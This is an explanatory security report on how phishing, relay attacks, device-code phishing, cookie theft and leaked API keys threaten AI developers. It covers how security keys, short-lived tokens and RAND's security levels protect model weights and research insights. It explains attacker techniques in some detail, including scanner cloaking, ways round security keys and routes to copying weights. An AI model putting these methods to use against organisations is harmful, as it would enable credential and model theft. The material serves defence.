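Attackers have found ways around each of these checks. Okta describes VoidProxy, a phishing service that criminals have used since at least January 2025 to steal Microsoft and Google logins. Each step defeats a different check:

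1. The emails come from legitimate mailing services, whose good reputation helps them past spam filters.
2. The links often go through a shortener, so the phishing domain doesn't appear in the message.
3. The phishing site first shows a human-verification check (a CAPTCHA), which most automated scanners can't pass.
4. If the site still detects a scanner, it shows a blank page with the word "Welcome!".
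5. Real visitors see a copy of the Microsoft or Google login page. If the account belongs to a company that uses Okta, a second page imitates that company's own login.

Steps 3 and 4 are cloaking. A scanner that receives only a puzzle or a blank page has no fake login form to detect. It can't treat every verification check as suspicious, because many legitimate websites use these checks to keep out bots.

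Microsoft described a larger campaign that used similar methods. Between 14 and 16 April 2026, attackers emailed more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations, 11 percent of them in technology and software. The emails claimed that the recipient's employer had opened a case about their conduct. The link was inside an attached PDF, and victims had to pass two verification checks before they reached a relay-phishing login page.

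The emails passed sender checks, which confirm only that a message comes from the domain it names, and the attackers probably controlled the domains they used. The campaign reached fewer than three people per organisation on average, so most companies would have seen too few messages to notice a pattern. Microsoft could see the pattern because it handles mail for so many of them.

Microsoft's mail system can also remove a message from inboxes after delivery, once the company learns that it is malicious, but this helps only people who haven't yet clicked. Software in the user's browser has an advantage over a remote scanner because the browser receives the real phishing page once the user passes the verification check. Against this campaign, Microsoft recommends browsers that support SmartScreen, its service for blocking malicious sites.

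A scanner has even less to work with in a targeted attack like TA419's, where the first emails contained no link.

### Defences that don't depend on reading

Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money spend it on technical protections instead of training. They recommend, among other things, a password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct domain.

None of the disguises above affects such a manager. It ignores a trusted name in the wrong part of the address, and a redirect or mixed writing directions don't change which domain the browser has contacted. An imitation login window also fails, because the manager checks the domain of the page on which the window is drawn.

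Some password managers accept any address under the saved login's registrable domain, which is convenient for companies with many login pages. But if outsiders can publish pages under that domain, one of them could host a fake login page that the manager accepts. A developer can avoid this by requiring an exact match of the full host name for its single sign-on page.

The main weakness is that employees may assume the password manager has malfunctioned when it offers nothing, because real services sometimes move their login pages to new domains. They may then copy the password across by hand. A company can make this less likely by keeping its login page at one fixed address and giving staff long random passwords that they never need to see or type. It can also teach them to stop and ask the security team whenever the manager doesn't fill in the password. This rule is easier to remember than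 how to read an address, but staff still have to follow it.

Staff can also avoid links by opening services from bookmarks or a company portal. This works well for routine logins but less well for a document that a colleague has just shared. Blocks on recently registered domains need no action from staff.

A password manager can't protect a code that someone types or a phone prompt that they approve, and an attacker who already has the password may need only the code or the approval. Someone using a hardware security key has no secret to copy into the wrong page.

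## What a hardware security key checks at login

A hardware security key signs a message that includes the site's domain name. Passwords, typed codes and phone approvals don't include the domain name, so relay phishing works against all of them.

### Why relay phishing gets past codes and approvals

Suppose an employee opens a relay's copy of the login page at `login.example.com`. The attacker's server opens the real page at the same moment.

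The real server confirms that the forwarded password matches its records, then requests a code. If it sent the code by text message, it checks that the same digits come back. If the code comes from an app, the app and the server each calculate it from a shared secret and the current time, and the server checks that the results match. Neither check shows whether the employee typed the code into the real site or a lookalike.

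A phone approval works no better, since the employee is trying to log in and expects the request. Some apps make the user match a number shown on the login page, which stops people from approving requests they never made. A relay still defeats this by copying the number from the real page to the fake one.

Checking a password or phone shows that the employee has the right one. The login server has no way to detect which page the employee is looking at, because its connection ends at the attacker's server, where it also sends the session cookie.

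Okta observed this with the phishing service VoidProxy. Attackers took over accounts that relied on codes or phone approvals, but failed against every account that used FastPass, Okta's login method tied to the site's domain. Okta sells FastPass, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the result is to be expected given how the two kinds of login work.

### A login with a security key, step by step

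Hardware security keys and passkeys follow WebAuthn, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. The first version dates from March 2019, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The current version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became official on 25 August.

The employee first registers the key with the site. The device creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can only check them. The private key stays inside the device. The site stores the public key and a credential ID, which is a label for the pair.

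Each key pair belongs to one site name. For a page at `login.example.com`, that name can be `login.example.com` or the broader `example.com`, but not `com` or a narrower name such as `m.login.example.com`.

A later login goes like this:

1. The server sends the page a challenge and the credential IDs registered to the account.
2. The page passes these to the browser and requests a signature. The browser takes the page's domain from its own connection, and it accepts a request only for that domain or a broader name above it. It writes the challenge and the page's true address into a short record called the client data.
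3. The browser sends the key the site name and a hash of the client data. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the original changes.
4. The key looks for a credential that it created for exactly this site name. The employee touches the key to show that somebody is there. The site can also require a PIN or a fingerprint.
5. The key signs, and the browser returns the signature and the client data to the server.

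With $H$ for the hash function SHA-256 and $\|$ for joining pieces of data end to end, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(H(\text{site name}) \,\|\, \text{flags} \,\|\, \text{counter} \,\|\, H(\text{client data})\big)$$

The flags record whether the user touched the key and whether the key checked a PIN or fingerprint. The counter goes up with each login on keys that support it. In an ordinary login, the signed message is 69 bytes long.

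The server verifies the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued, that the page's address is one it expects, and that the hashed site name is its own. A signature recorded during an earlier login fails because it covers an old challenge. If the counter hasn't risen since the last login, somebody may have copied the key, though W3C treats this as a warning, not proof.

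The browser supplies the domain name at login, and a web page can't change it, so the login never depends on the employee reading, typing or confirming the name.

### The same login on a lookalike domain

Suppose an attacker owns a homograph of `example.com` that looks identical on the screen, and runs a relay at the matching login address. The employee opens the link and enters a user name. The attacker's server starts a login at the real site, receives a genuine challenge and credential IDs, and passes them to the fake page.

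If the fake page requests a signature for `login.example.com`, the browser compares that name with the domain it is connected to, whose encoded form starts with `xn--`. The names don't match, so the browser returns a security error and the key never receives the request.

The fake page can instead request a signature for its own domain, and the browser will allow that, but the key has no credential for that domain. Sending the real site's credential IDs doesn't help, because the key created those credentials for a different domain. The browser reports that it can't find a suitable key.

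Even if a faulty key signed a login request from a fake page, the real server would reject the signature. The signed data would include the hash of the wrong site name and the address of the fake page, and the attacker can't correct either without invalidating the signature. An attacker could build a browser that reports a false domain, but that browser couldn't use the employee's key, which is plugged into the employee's computer.

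The fake page could also ask the employee to register the key again. The key would then create a new key pair for the homograph, and the real server would have no record of the new public key.

A homograph fails even if it looks identical to the real address, because the browser and the key compare encoded characters rather than their appearance. Fake login windows also fail, because the browser checks the domain of the page that drew them.

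A company's own settings can weaken this protection. A credential registered for `example.com` works on every page under that domain, which creates the same risk as a password manager that accepts the whole domain. The company can avoid most of that risk by registering keys only for the login host and accepting signatures only from that host's exact address. The 2026 standard also lets a site name related domains that may use its credentials, at least five of them according to PPC Land. A short list is safer because a hijacked page on any listed domain could request a valid signature.

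### Google's staff and users

In early 2017, Google began requiring physical security keys for all employees, who had previously used codes from an app. In July 2018, when the company had more than 85,000 employees, a spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change.

Taken at face value, that is zero takeovers in roughly 127,000 employee-years. At 95 percent confidence, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about one takeover per 42,500 employee-years, or one every eight or nine years at a company of 5,000 people.

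The statement is weaker evidence than it appears from the arithmetic. It covers only takeovers that Google noticed and gives no number for the years before 2017, so it can't show how many the keys prevented. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) points out that the statement doesn't rule out every kind of theft by phishers. An employee may well have typed a password into a fake page without losing the account.

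In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) compared login methods by analysing attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. They used lists of accounts whose passwords attackers had stolen, then looked up which extra login step Google had required and whether the attacker had passed it. The data included 50,867 such steps in attacks that began with phishing, and 453 in targeted attacks on 214 accounts.

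| Extra login step | Blocked in ordinary phishing | Blocked in targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Approval on a phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 28 | Both of 2 attacks |

Text-message codes did worse than phone approvals. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this is because an approval request shows the location and type of the device trying to log in, so an alert user can refuse it, while a text message contains only the code. Text codes can also stay valid for hours or days, while app codes change every 30 to 60 seconds.

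The 100 percent figure for security keys is based on very few attacks. A margin of error of 28 points implies about a dozen cases, and blocking twelve out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate as low as 78 percent. Two out of two is compatible with a rate as low as 22 percent. These counts are too small to establish that keys stop phishing. The protocol is a better reason to believe they do, and the data contain no case against it.

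The figures for codes and approvals rest on much larger samples, and the gap between ordinary and targeted attacks matters for an AI developer. If an attacker holds the passwords of ten employees and each login is an independent trial, the chance of getting into at least one account at the rates for targeted attacks would be about 94 percent with text-message codes (1 − 0.76¹⁰) and about 65 percent with phone approvals. Both figures may be too low today, because many of the phishers in the 2018 data had only a stolen password, whereas relay phishing services now forward codes automatically.

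### One campaign against two companies

In July 2022 attackers texted the staff of many technology companies links to copies of their company's Okta login page. More than 130 companies were targets, according to Cloudflare. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that the company's security team often saw several phishing sites aimed at the same organisation within hours. Two of the targets, Twilio and Cloudflare, published detailed accounts.

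Twilio reports that the attackers, posing as its IT department, sent hundreds of messages to current and former employees. Some employees entered their credentials, but Twilio doesn't say how many. The attackers used those credentials to get into internal tools and access the data of 209 customers. They also got into the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes, and registered extra devices on them. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August, about three weeks after the messages, and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August.

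Okta sent text-message codes through two services, one of which was Twilio, and switched to the other after Twilio told it that the attackers in the breach had reached data relevant to Okta. Text codes pass through companies that neither the employee nor the employer controls.

On 20 July, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received phishing messages in less than a minute. The attackers had registered their lookalike domain, which combined the names of Cloudflare and Okta in ordinary letters, less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare watches for new domains that use its name, but this one hadn't yet appeared in the published list of new .com names (Cloudflare, 2022).

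Three of the 76 employees entered their user names and passwords. The fake page would then have requested a one-time code and forwarded it to the attackers in time to use it. But Cloudflare doesn't use such codes. According to a later post by Cloudflare (2022), it had allowed only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021. Its logs show that the attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but failed because they had no key.

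Employees began reporting the messages within a minute, and the company's network filter was blocking the domain on corporate devices two minutes after the first messages. But some messages had gone to personal phones, and the site stayed up for another 34 minutes. The quick response alone would not have protected the three accounts if the attackers had needed only a code.

The Twilio and Cloudflare cases are as close to a controlled comparison as public evidence gets, because the attacks were so similar in method and timing. But the companies differed in many ways, and each wrote its own account. Cloudflare also sells the filter and access software it credits, though not the keys. The most direct evidence is the failed logins at Cloudflare, where the attackers had correct passwords but the key requirement stopped them. Twilio evidently drew the same conclusion, because it later gave security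 keys to all its employees.

### Ways round a key

A key protects only the logins that require it. If an account also accepts a text-message code, a relay page can display a message that the key isn't working and ask for the code instead. Removing the weaker options prevents this, but then an employee who loses a key can't work.

Lost and forgotten keys can keep people from logging in. When Google requested a key from users with two-step login on familiar devices, only 67 percent passed, compared with 82 percent for text-message codes. Nearly everyone who tried to use the key succeeded, so the most likely explanation is that many didn't have it with them. W3C recommends letting people register several credentials, so a company can give each employee a spare key instead of relying on codes as a backup.

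Registering a new key also needs protection, because an intruder who gets into an account once can add their own. A company can prevent this by requiring an existing key before it accepts a new one.

An employee who has lost every key may phone the help desk, but an attacker can make the same call. Okta advises companies to set a standard procedure for confirming the identity of remote staff who contact IT support, and for staff to confirm the identity of support workers who contact them. An incident at Twilio shows why staff need to check too. In June 2022, an employee there gave credentials to an attacker over the phone, weeks before the phishing text messages.

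W3C's workplace example shows how to replace a key safely. The employer mails the employee a key that it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so an attacker would have to intercept both.

Attackers can also get around the key by using the genuine site, in an attack called device-code phishing. Televisions and command-line programs often can't show a login page, so they display a short code that the user enters on a real login page on another device. The attacker starts such a login and sends the victim the code. The victim goes to the correct address, uses the key correctly and approves the attacker's session. A November 2026 campaign with fake invitations to OpenAI and Anthropic events used this method on Microsoft accounts, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites*.

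A hardware security key can't detect device-code phishing, because the victim logs in on the real domain. A company can switch off device-code logins, with exceptions for the few accounts and machines that need them. An AI developer might need many exceptions, since engineers often log in to cloud services from the command line on remote machines. Tools that open an ordinary browser window on the engineer's own laptop avoid the problem.

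Malware on an employee's computer also gets around a key, as SweetSpecter's would have done at OpenAI. It can even wait for the next touch of the key. In the attack on Cloudflare, the fake page would have gone on to download remote-control software, but no employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation. Okta recommends allowing access to sensitive applications only from managed devices, meaning computers that the employer administers and protects. This also hinders relay phishing, because the attacker's server isn't a managed device.

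A synced passkey is copied between a person's devices through an account with a provider such as Apple or Google. It resists lookalike domains as well as a hardware key does, but someone who takes over the provider account may be able to obtain the passkey. The signed flags show whether a credential can be copied this way, so a company can refuse such credentials for its most sensitive systems.

W3C's security model assumes that the key is physically near the computer and communicates directly with the browser. W3C warns that if a login design lets a remote party send requests to the user's device, people can be tricked into approving them, and the browser may no longer be able to check the site name.

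### Sessions tied to one device

WebAuthn protects the login, but not the session cookie that the site issues afterwards. Malware can read cookies from the browser's files or memory and send them to an attacker, who then needs neither the password nor the key. Thieves bundle and sell stolen cookies, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026).

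An earlier attempt to fix this, called token binding, tied sessions to the device that opened them. Most major browser makers withdrew support for it, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security-key protocols.

Google's newer attempt is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). At login, the browser creates a key pair for the session. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* explains that Chrome on Windows keeps the private key in the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer. The site can issue cookies that expire quickly and require a new signature from the device before renewing them. A stolen cookie then soon stops working, because the thief can't copy the key out of the chip to renew it.

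Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced on 9 April, in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, that DBSC was publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow. On 28 May, Google reported in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that DBSC was on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Google Workspace, its office suite. CyberInsider reports that Google measured fewer successful session hijackings on services that adopted DBSC early, and that Okta took part in the trials.

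Both the website and the browser must support this protection. An AI developer's staff who use Workspace on Windows laptops get it automatically for mail and documents, but many engineers use Macs or Linux machines. The developer's internal tools get it only if someone adds support. Malware that stays on an employee's computer can also keep using the session from there.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) can't stop relay phishing by itself, so employees still need security keys. In a relay, the login happens on the attacker's machine, so the site would tie the session to that machine. The security key ensures that the session starts in the employee's own browser, and DBSC then ties it to the employee's device.

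Where DBSC isn't available, a company can limit the damage from stolen cookies in other ways. Okta recommends tying administrators' sessions to their network address and requiring a new login before sensitive actions. Twilio shortened the life of its employees' login tokens after its breach.

### What NIST asks for

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of assurance for logins. Level 1 accepts a password alone. Level 2 requires two factors, and Level 3 also requires one of them to be a private key that nobody can export from its device.

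| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Optional | Site must offer it | Mandatory |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Maximum time before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (mandatory) |
| Maximum time without activity | Optional | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A site can meet Level 2 by offering security keys, even if most of its users still log in with typed codes. NIST is stricter with federal agencies, which must require staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant logins for federal information systems. This rule would cover an AI developer's employees when they log in to an agency's systems, but not when they log in to their own company's.

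An AI developer could voluntarily adopt Level 3 for accounts that can reach model weights, which would rule out codes and synced passkeys. Level 3's time limits would help less, because a stolen session could still last up to 12 hours, and copying the two-terabyte model in the earlier example takes only about four and a half hours.

### What AI developers have said

In 2018, a Google spokesperson said that security keys were the basis of all account access for employees, but that how often employees had to use them depended on the application and the user's risk at the time. Google offered users an optional set of stricter protections called Advanced Protection, which works with security keys. Doerfler and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, called keys the best immediate option for people at high risk.

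The 2018 statement is evidence that a very large company can require keys of everyone. It is weaker evidence of Google's practice in 2026, because it predates Google's current AI models and much of its present workforce. A developer that says it "uses security keys" may still accept a text-message code as backup. To judge the protection, an outsider would need to know whether every account requires a key, including contractors' accounts, and what happens when an employee loses a key.

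## What stands between a stolen login and API keys or model weights

Attackers will steal some logins even at a company that requires hardware security keys. What they gain depends on what the account can access. API credentials are far easier to copy than model weights, so the two need different protection.

### Why a copied key works without a login

A program running unattended can't prove its identity by touching a device, as an employee can, so it sends its API credential with every request. The server looks up which account the credential belongs to, checks that nobody has revoked it, and carries out the request. Engineers call this a bearer credential because the server treats whoever holds it as the owner.

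That exchange doesn't involve a password, a code or a device. A hardware security key protects the page where an employee creates an API key, but not the API key itself. Changing the employee's password usually leaves the API key working. An intruder who holds a phished session for ten minutes can copy or create a key and use it for months, unless the company then revokes every key the account could see.

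Stolen customer keys already have a market. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had collected keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI service and resold access to the models. A large supply of such keys could also help a developer copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a great many of the other model's answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had distilled the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

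Stolen employee credentials could make distillation easier. Providers limit how many requests each customer can send, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, notes that an intruder with an employee's credentials might be able to reset those limits.

### How keys leak without phishing

The best-known leaks of AI companies' keys happened without deception, typically because an engineer wrote a key into some code while testing it and later published the code. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, keeps every earlier version, so the key stays in the history even if the engineer later deletes it from the code.

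KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2025 that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published an API key on the code-hosting site GitHub. The key opened at least 60 private models, some of them apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. In July a US government employee published another xAI key, which opened 52 models. Both keys let their holder use the models, which is not the same as copying the weights.

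Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub so that others could download open-source models, but the link contained a token with full control of the whole storage account. Wiz, a cloud security company, found in 2023 that the link exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token was due to expire in 2051. Anyone with the link had this access without logging in, so an attacker did not need a fake page to steal a login.

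In January 2025, Wiz also found that a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek was accessible from the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API secrets.

Accidental leaks of secrets in code are common. Wiz reported in November 2025 that 65 percent of the companies on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading private AI firms had leaked working secrets on GitHub. GitGuardian counted about 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, and those for AI services rose 81 percent in a year to nearly 1.3 million. Most of these secrets belong to customers and hobbyists, so the totals are weak evidence about frontier developers' own staff.

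RAND cites an earlier finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub contained an unprotected secret. At that rate, an engineering team that saved 10,000 changes a week would save about 55 containing secrets. Even if all the team's code stayed private, an attacker who phished an engineer could search it. The attacker could also search the engineer's mailbox for passwords. In a survey cited by RAND, 62 percent of employees said they shared passwords by text message or email.

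### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A company can replace many permanent keys with short-lived tokens. Cloud services can check which machine or job is running a program and give it a token that expires after, say, an hour. A thief who copies such a token at a random moment has about half an hour on average to use it. A thief who stays on the machine can keep requesting new ones, so short-lived tokens help most against thieves who find secrets later in code, logs or messages.

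Thieves can now work so quickly that a security team can be too late if it waits until the next morning to read its alerts. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who directed a team of AI agents to compromise other organisations' credentials.

Narrow permissions limit the loss while a stolen credential still works. An issuer can restrict a key to one project or one model, block it from creating other keys, and accept it only from the company's own network addresses. The address restriction means a thief has to get inside the network before using the key, which gives the security team another chance to notice.

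Spending limits can reduce losses from customers' stolen API keys. If a key has a cap of $50 a day, a thief who uses it for ten days can cost its owner at most $500. These limits do little to protect internal credentials, because reading a private code repository may not incur any charge.

GitHub scans public code for strings that look like known types of key and notifies the companies that issued them. Anthropic deactivates its customers' keys when it receives such a notice. GitHub can also refuse to publish code that contains a recognisable key, which is better because thieves scan public code too. In the first xAI case, scanning detected the leak, but the response failed because the early alert went only to the person who had made the mistake. Automatic revocation would have closed that two-month gap, but companies hesitate to use it partly because it can break a working product without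 warning.

A developer can also plant fake keys. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one reveals that somebody has been searching the company's files. RAND recommends such decoys, known as honeypots, among its measures against organised criminals.

### The routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its study of model weights. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from attacks on outdated software to bribery and military takeover. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of them.

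Phishing is a form of social engineering, one of four entries in a category called "Compromising Existing Credentials". The others are guessing passwords, using credentials left exposed, and expanding access that an intruder already has. A phisher who wants weights will usually need to expand their access too, since the first person to fall for a fake page is unlikely to have access to the weights.

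The 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager, shows how attackers can expand their access. They wanted decryption keys that only four of the company's engineers could reach. They broke into one engineer's home computer through an outdated media program, recorded the master password as the engineer typed it, and opened the store that held the keys. Restricting access to four people did not protect the keys, because the attackers could work out whom to target. Allowing the store to be opened only from company-managed computers would have blocked this route.

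In the same year, an attacker phished one Uber employee and got past an approval app. RAND notes that the attacker then reached the company's security-management software and used it to run code on other machines. A login to an administrator's tool can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a researcher's login, even if the administrator has no permission to read weights.

### What each security level asks of staff

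RAND defines five classes of attacker and five security levels. Each level should stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND's later report on the theft of research ideas repeats these definitions, including the attackers' budgets. The table lists the rules most relevant to a phished login. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Login rules | Access to weights |
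|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Password plus a text-message or app code | Limited to relevant groups of staff, with a log |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Hardware security key for sensitive actions | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | No permanent access; permissions need renewal | Restricted interfaces, few people, approval by at least two people for sensitive code changes |
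| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Strong random passwords; specially secured devices | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's help | No recovery route for lost keys | A completely isolated network and supervision of everyone who enters |

Relay phishing defeats the login rules at level 1. RAND cites a service that got past two-step logins for $400 a month, well within an amateur's $1,000 budget. Level 2 closes that route by requiring hardware keys. Employees must use the key for every sensitive action, or for any action more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after the last touch. An intruder with a stolen session would then get a minute of access to the weights rather than the 12 hours that NIST's strictest level permits.

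Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Phishers who have taken over an employee's computer look like insiders to the company's systems, so level 3's measures against dishonest staff also work against them.

The main measure is to stop even authorised people from reading the weights directly. Researchers can instead send a model inputs and get outputs, or run their own code in a closed environment that releases only a little data. At level 3, RAND suggests at most 100 people who can run their own code this way, 50 who can work with the weights freely in an isolated room, and 20 who can make copies. Each copy of the full weights also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

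The number of approvers matters as much as the number of approvals. Suppose, for illustration, that a phisher can take over any given approver with a probability of 10 percent, that the attempts are independent, and that any two approvers can authorise a copy. With $n$ approvers, the chance of getting at least two is

$$P = 1 - 0.9^{n} - n \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{n-1}$$

If each approver independently has a 10 percent chance of being phished, the chance that at least two are phished is about 8 percent with five approvers, 61 percent with 20 and 97 percent with 50. Requiring a second signature would therefore add little protection at a company with 50 possible approvers. Real attacks would be harder, since the attacker would have to control both accounts at once without either person noticing, and 10 percent would be far too high for staff who use hardware keys.

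Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts agreed much more about levels 1 and 2 than about the higher ones. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

### How long a copy would take

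A limit on outgoing data turns the size of the weights into a defence. The time $t$ needed to copy a file of size $S$ at a maximum rate $B$ is

$$t = \frac{S}{B}$$

In the earlier example, a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each gives $S$ = 2 terabytes. A thief may need less. RAND notes that a model often works well with only four bits per parameter, which would cut the file to 500 gigabytes, and that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous, which would cut it further to 125 gigabytes. The first two rates below are assumptions for illustration, and the others use example limits that RAND proposes.

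| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes | 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 571 years | 143 years | 36 years |
| One researcher's quota of 1 gigabyte a month | 167 years | 42 years | 10 years |
| 50 researchers' quotas combined | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |

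A personal quota makes one phished researcher almost useless to someone stealing weights. The last row is more worrying. RAND suggests capping access at 50 accounts with quotas and keeping total output below about 1 percent of the weights per year. For the 2-terabyte model, that total would be 20 gigabytes, but 50 full quotas would allow 600, so a developer would need to enforce the total separately.

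The calculation assumes that the intruder can't raise the limit. If one engineer can edit the network settings, an intruder who phishes that engineer can remove the limit. RAND therefore asks for two people to approve changes to security code at level 3, and for limits built into hardware at level 4.

Limits are also harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. A service that generates a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day at about four bytes each sends out about 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the model in the example. The developer can't cap that total without cutting off customers. It can let out only text, through a narrow interface, and watch for output that doesn't look like language, but a thief still has a large volume of text in which to hide the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective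 and harmful to normal work.

### Research ideas are easier to reach

A phisher who can't get the weights may still want to know how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, is about the theft of techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance.

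These insights are in code, design documents, slides and messages, as well as in people's heads. A limit on outgoing data does little to protect them, since even the strictest limit in the table, 400 kilobytes an hour, lets out roughly 65,000 words of plain text per hour. An ordinary work login that opens mail, chat and shared documents might be enough to steal them, but it would normally give no access to the weights.

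Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes, most of them taken from the study of weights. Six are new, including drawing information out of staff in conversation and looking over somebody's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted judged each route feasible or not, and rated social engineering and exposed credentials as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. These ratings are informed opinion and don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

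Those experts worried most about people giving information away, which may not require a stolen login. The fake advisory committee that TA419 used against policy experts could have collected a researcher's opinions as easily as a password.

AI tools inside the company add another route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show users material they have no permission to open. Someone with a phished account could then use the assistant to search for that material. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it.

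A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. The method may still be worth more to a rival AI company or a state with those resources, because it can improve later models.

Two known cases are consistent with this, though neither is known to have involved phishing. Early in 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

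The main defence is compartmentalisation, which lets each person and system see only the parts of the work they need. It slows research that depends on people sharing ideas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be worse for insights than for weights. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 with its weights and level 2 with its insights. Phishing would then remain a realistic way to get the insights long after it had stopped being one for the weights.

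### What developers say they do

In a May 2024 post, OpenAI described protections that it thought the industry still had to build, such as weights that stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which it published that June, described existing practice. Several people had to approve access to stored research weights, permissions expired, and the research network could send data only to approved destinations. An intruder with one phished account would therefore have needed a colleague's approval to reach the weights and an approved destination to send them to.

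The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since tightened these rules. It kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, checked fingerprints at certain doors, and limited discussion of sensitive projects to staff cleared for them, a rule that protects insights as well as weights.

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its report describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and a rule that staff computers run only approved software. It also describes early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic's reason for these limits is that the large size of the weights helps the defender, as the calculation above also shows.

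Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, including staff with access to systems that process weights. Anthropic still had to defend against outside criminals who phish those staff. But RAND's reasoning about insiders applies in reverse, since a company that doesn't have to stop a dishonest engineer may also have fewer defences against an intruder using an engineer's computer.

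According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still listed sophisticated insiders and states with chains of unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, recommends security levels that match RAND's, with level 2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also argues that one company's security has much less value to society if other developers don't match it, because a thief can target the least protected one. The framework sets goals but doesn't report which of them Google has met.

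These are the companies' own accounts. The *Financial Times* gave a less favourable one on 4 December 2026, reporting that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story.

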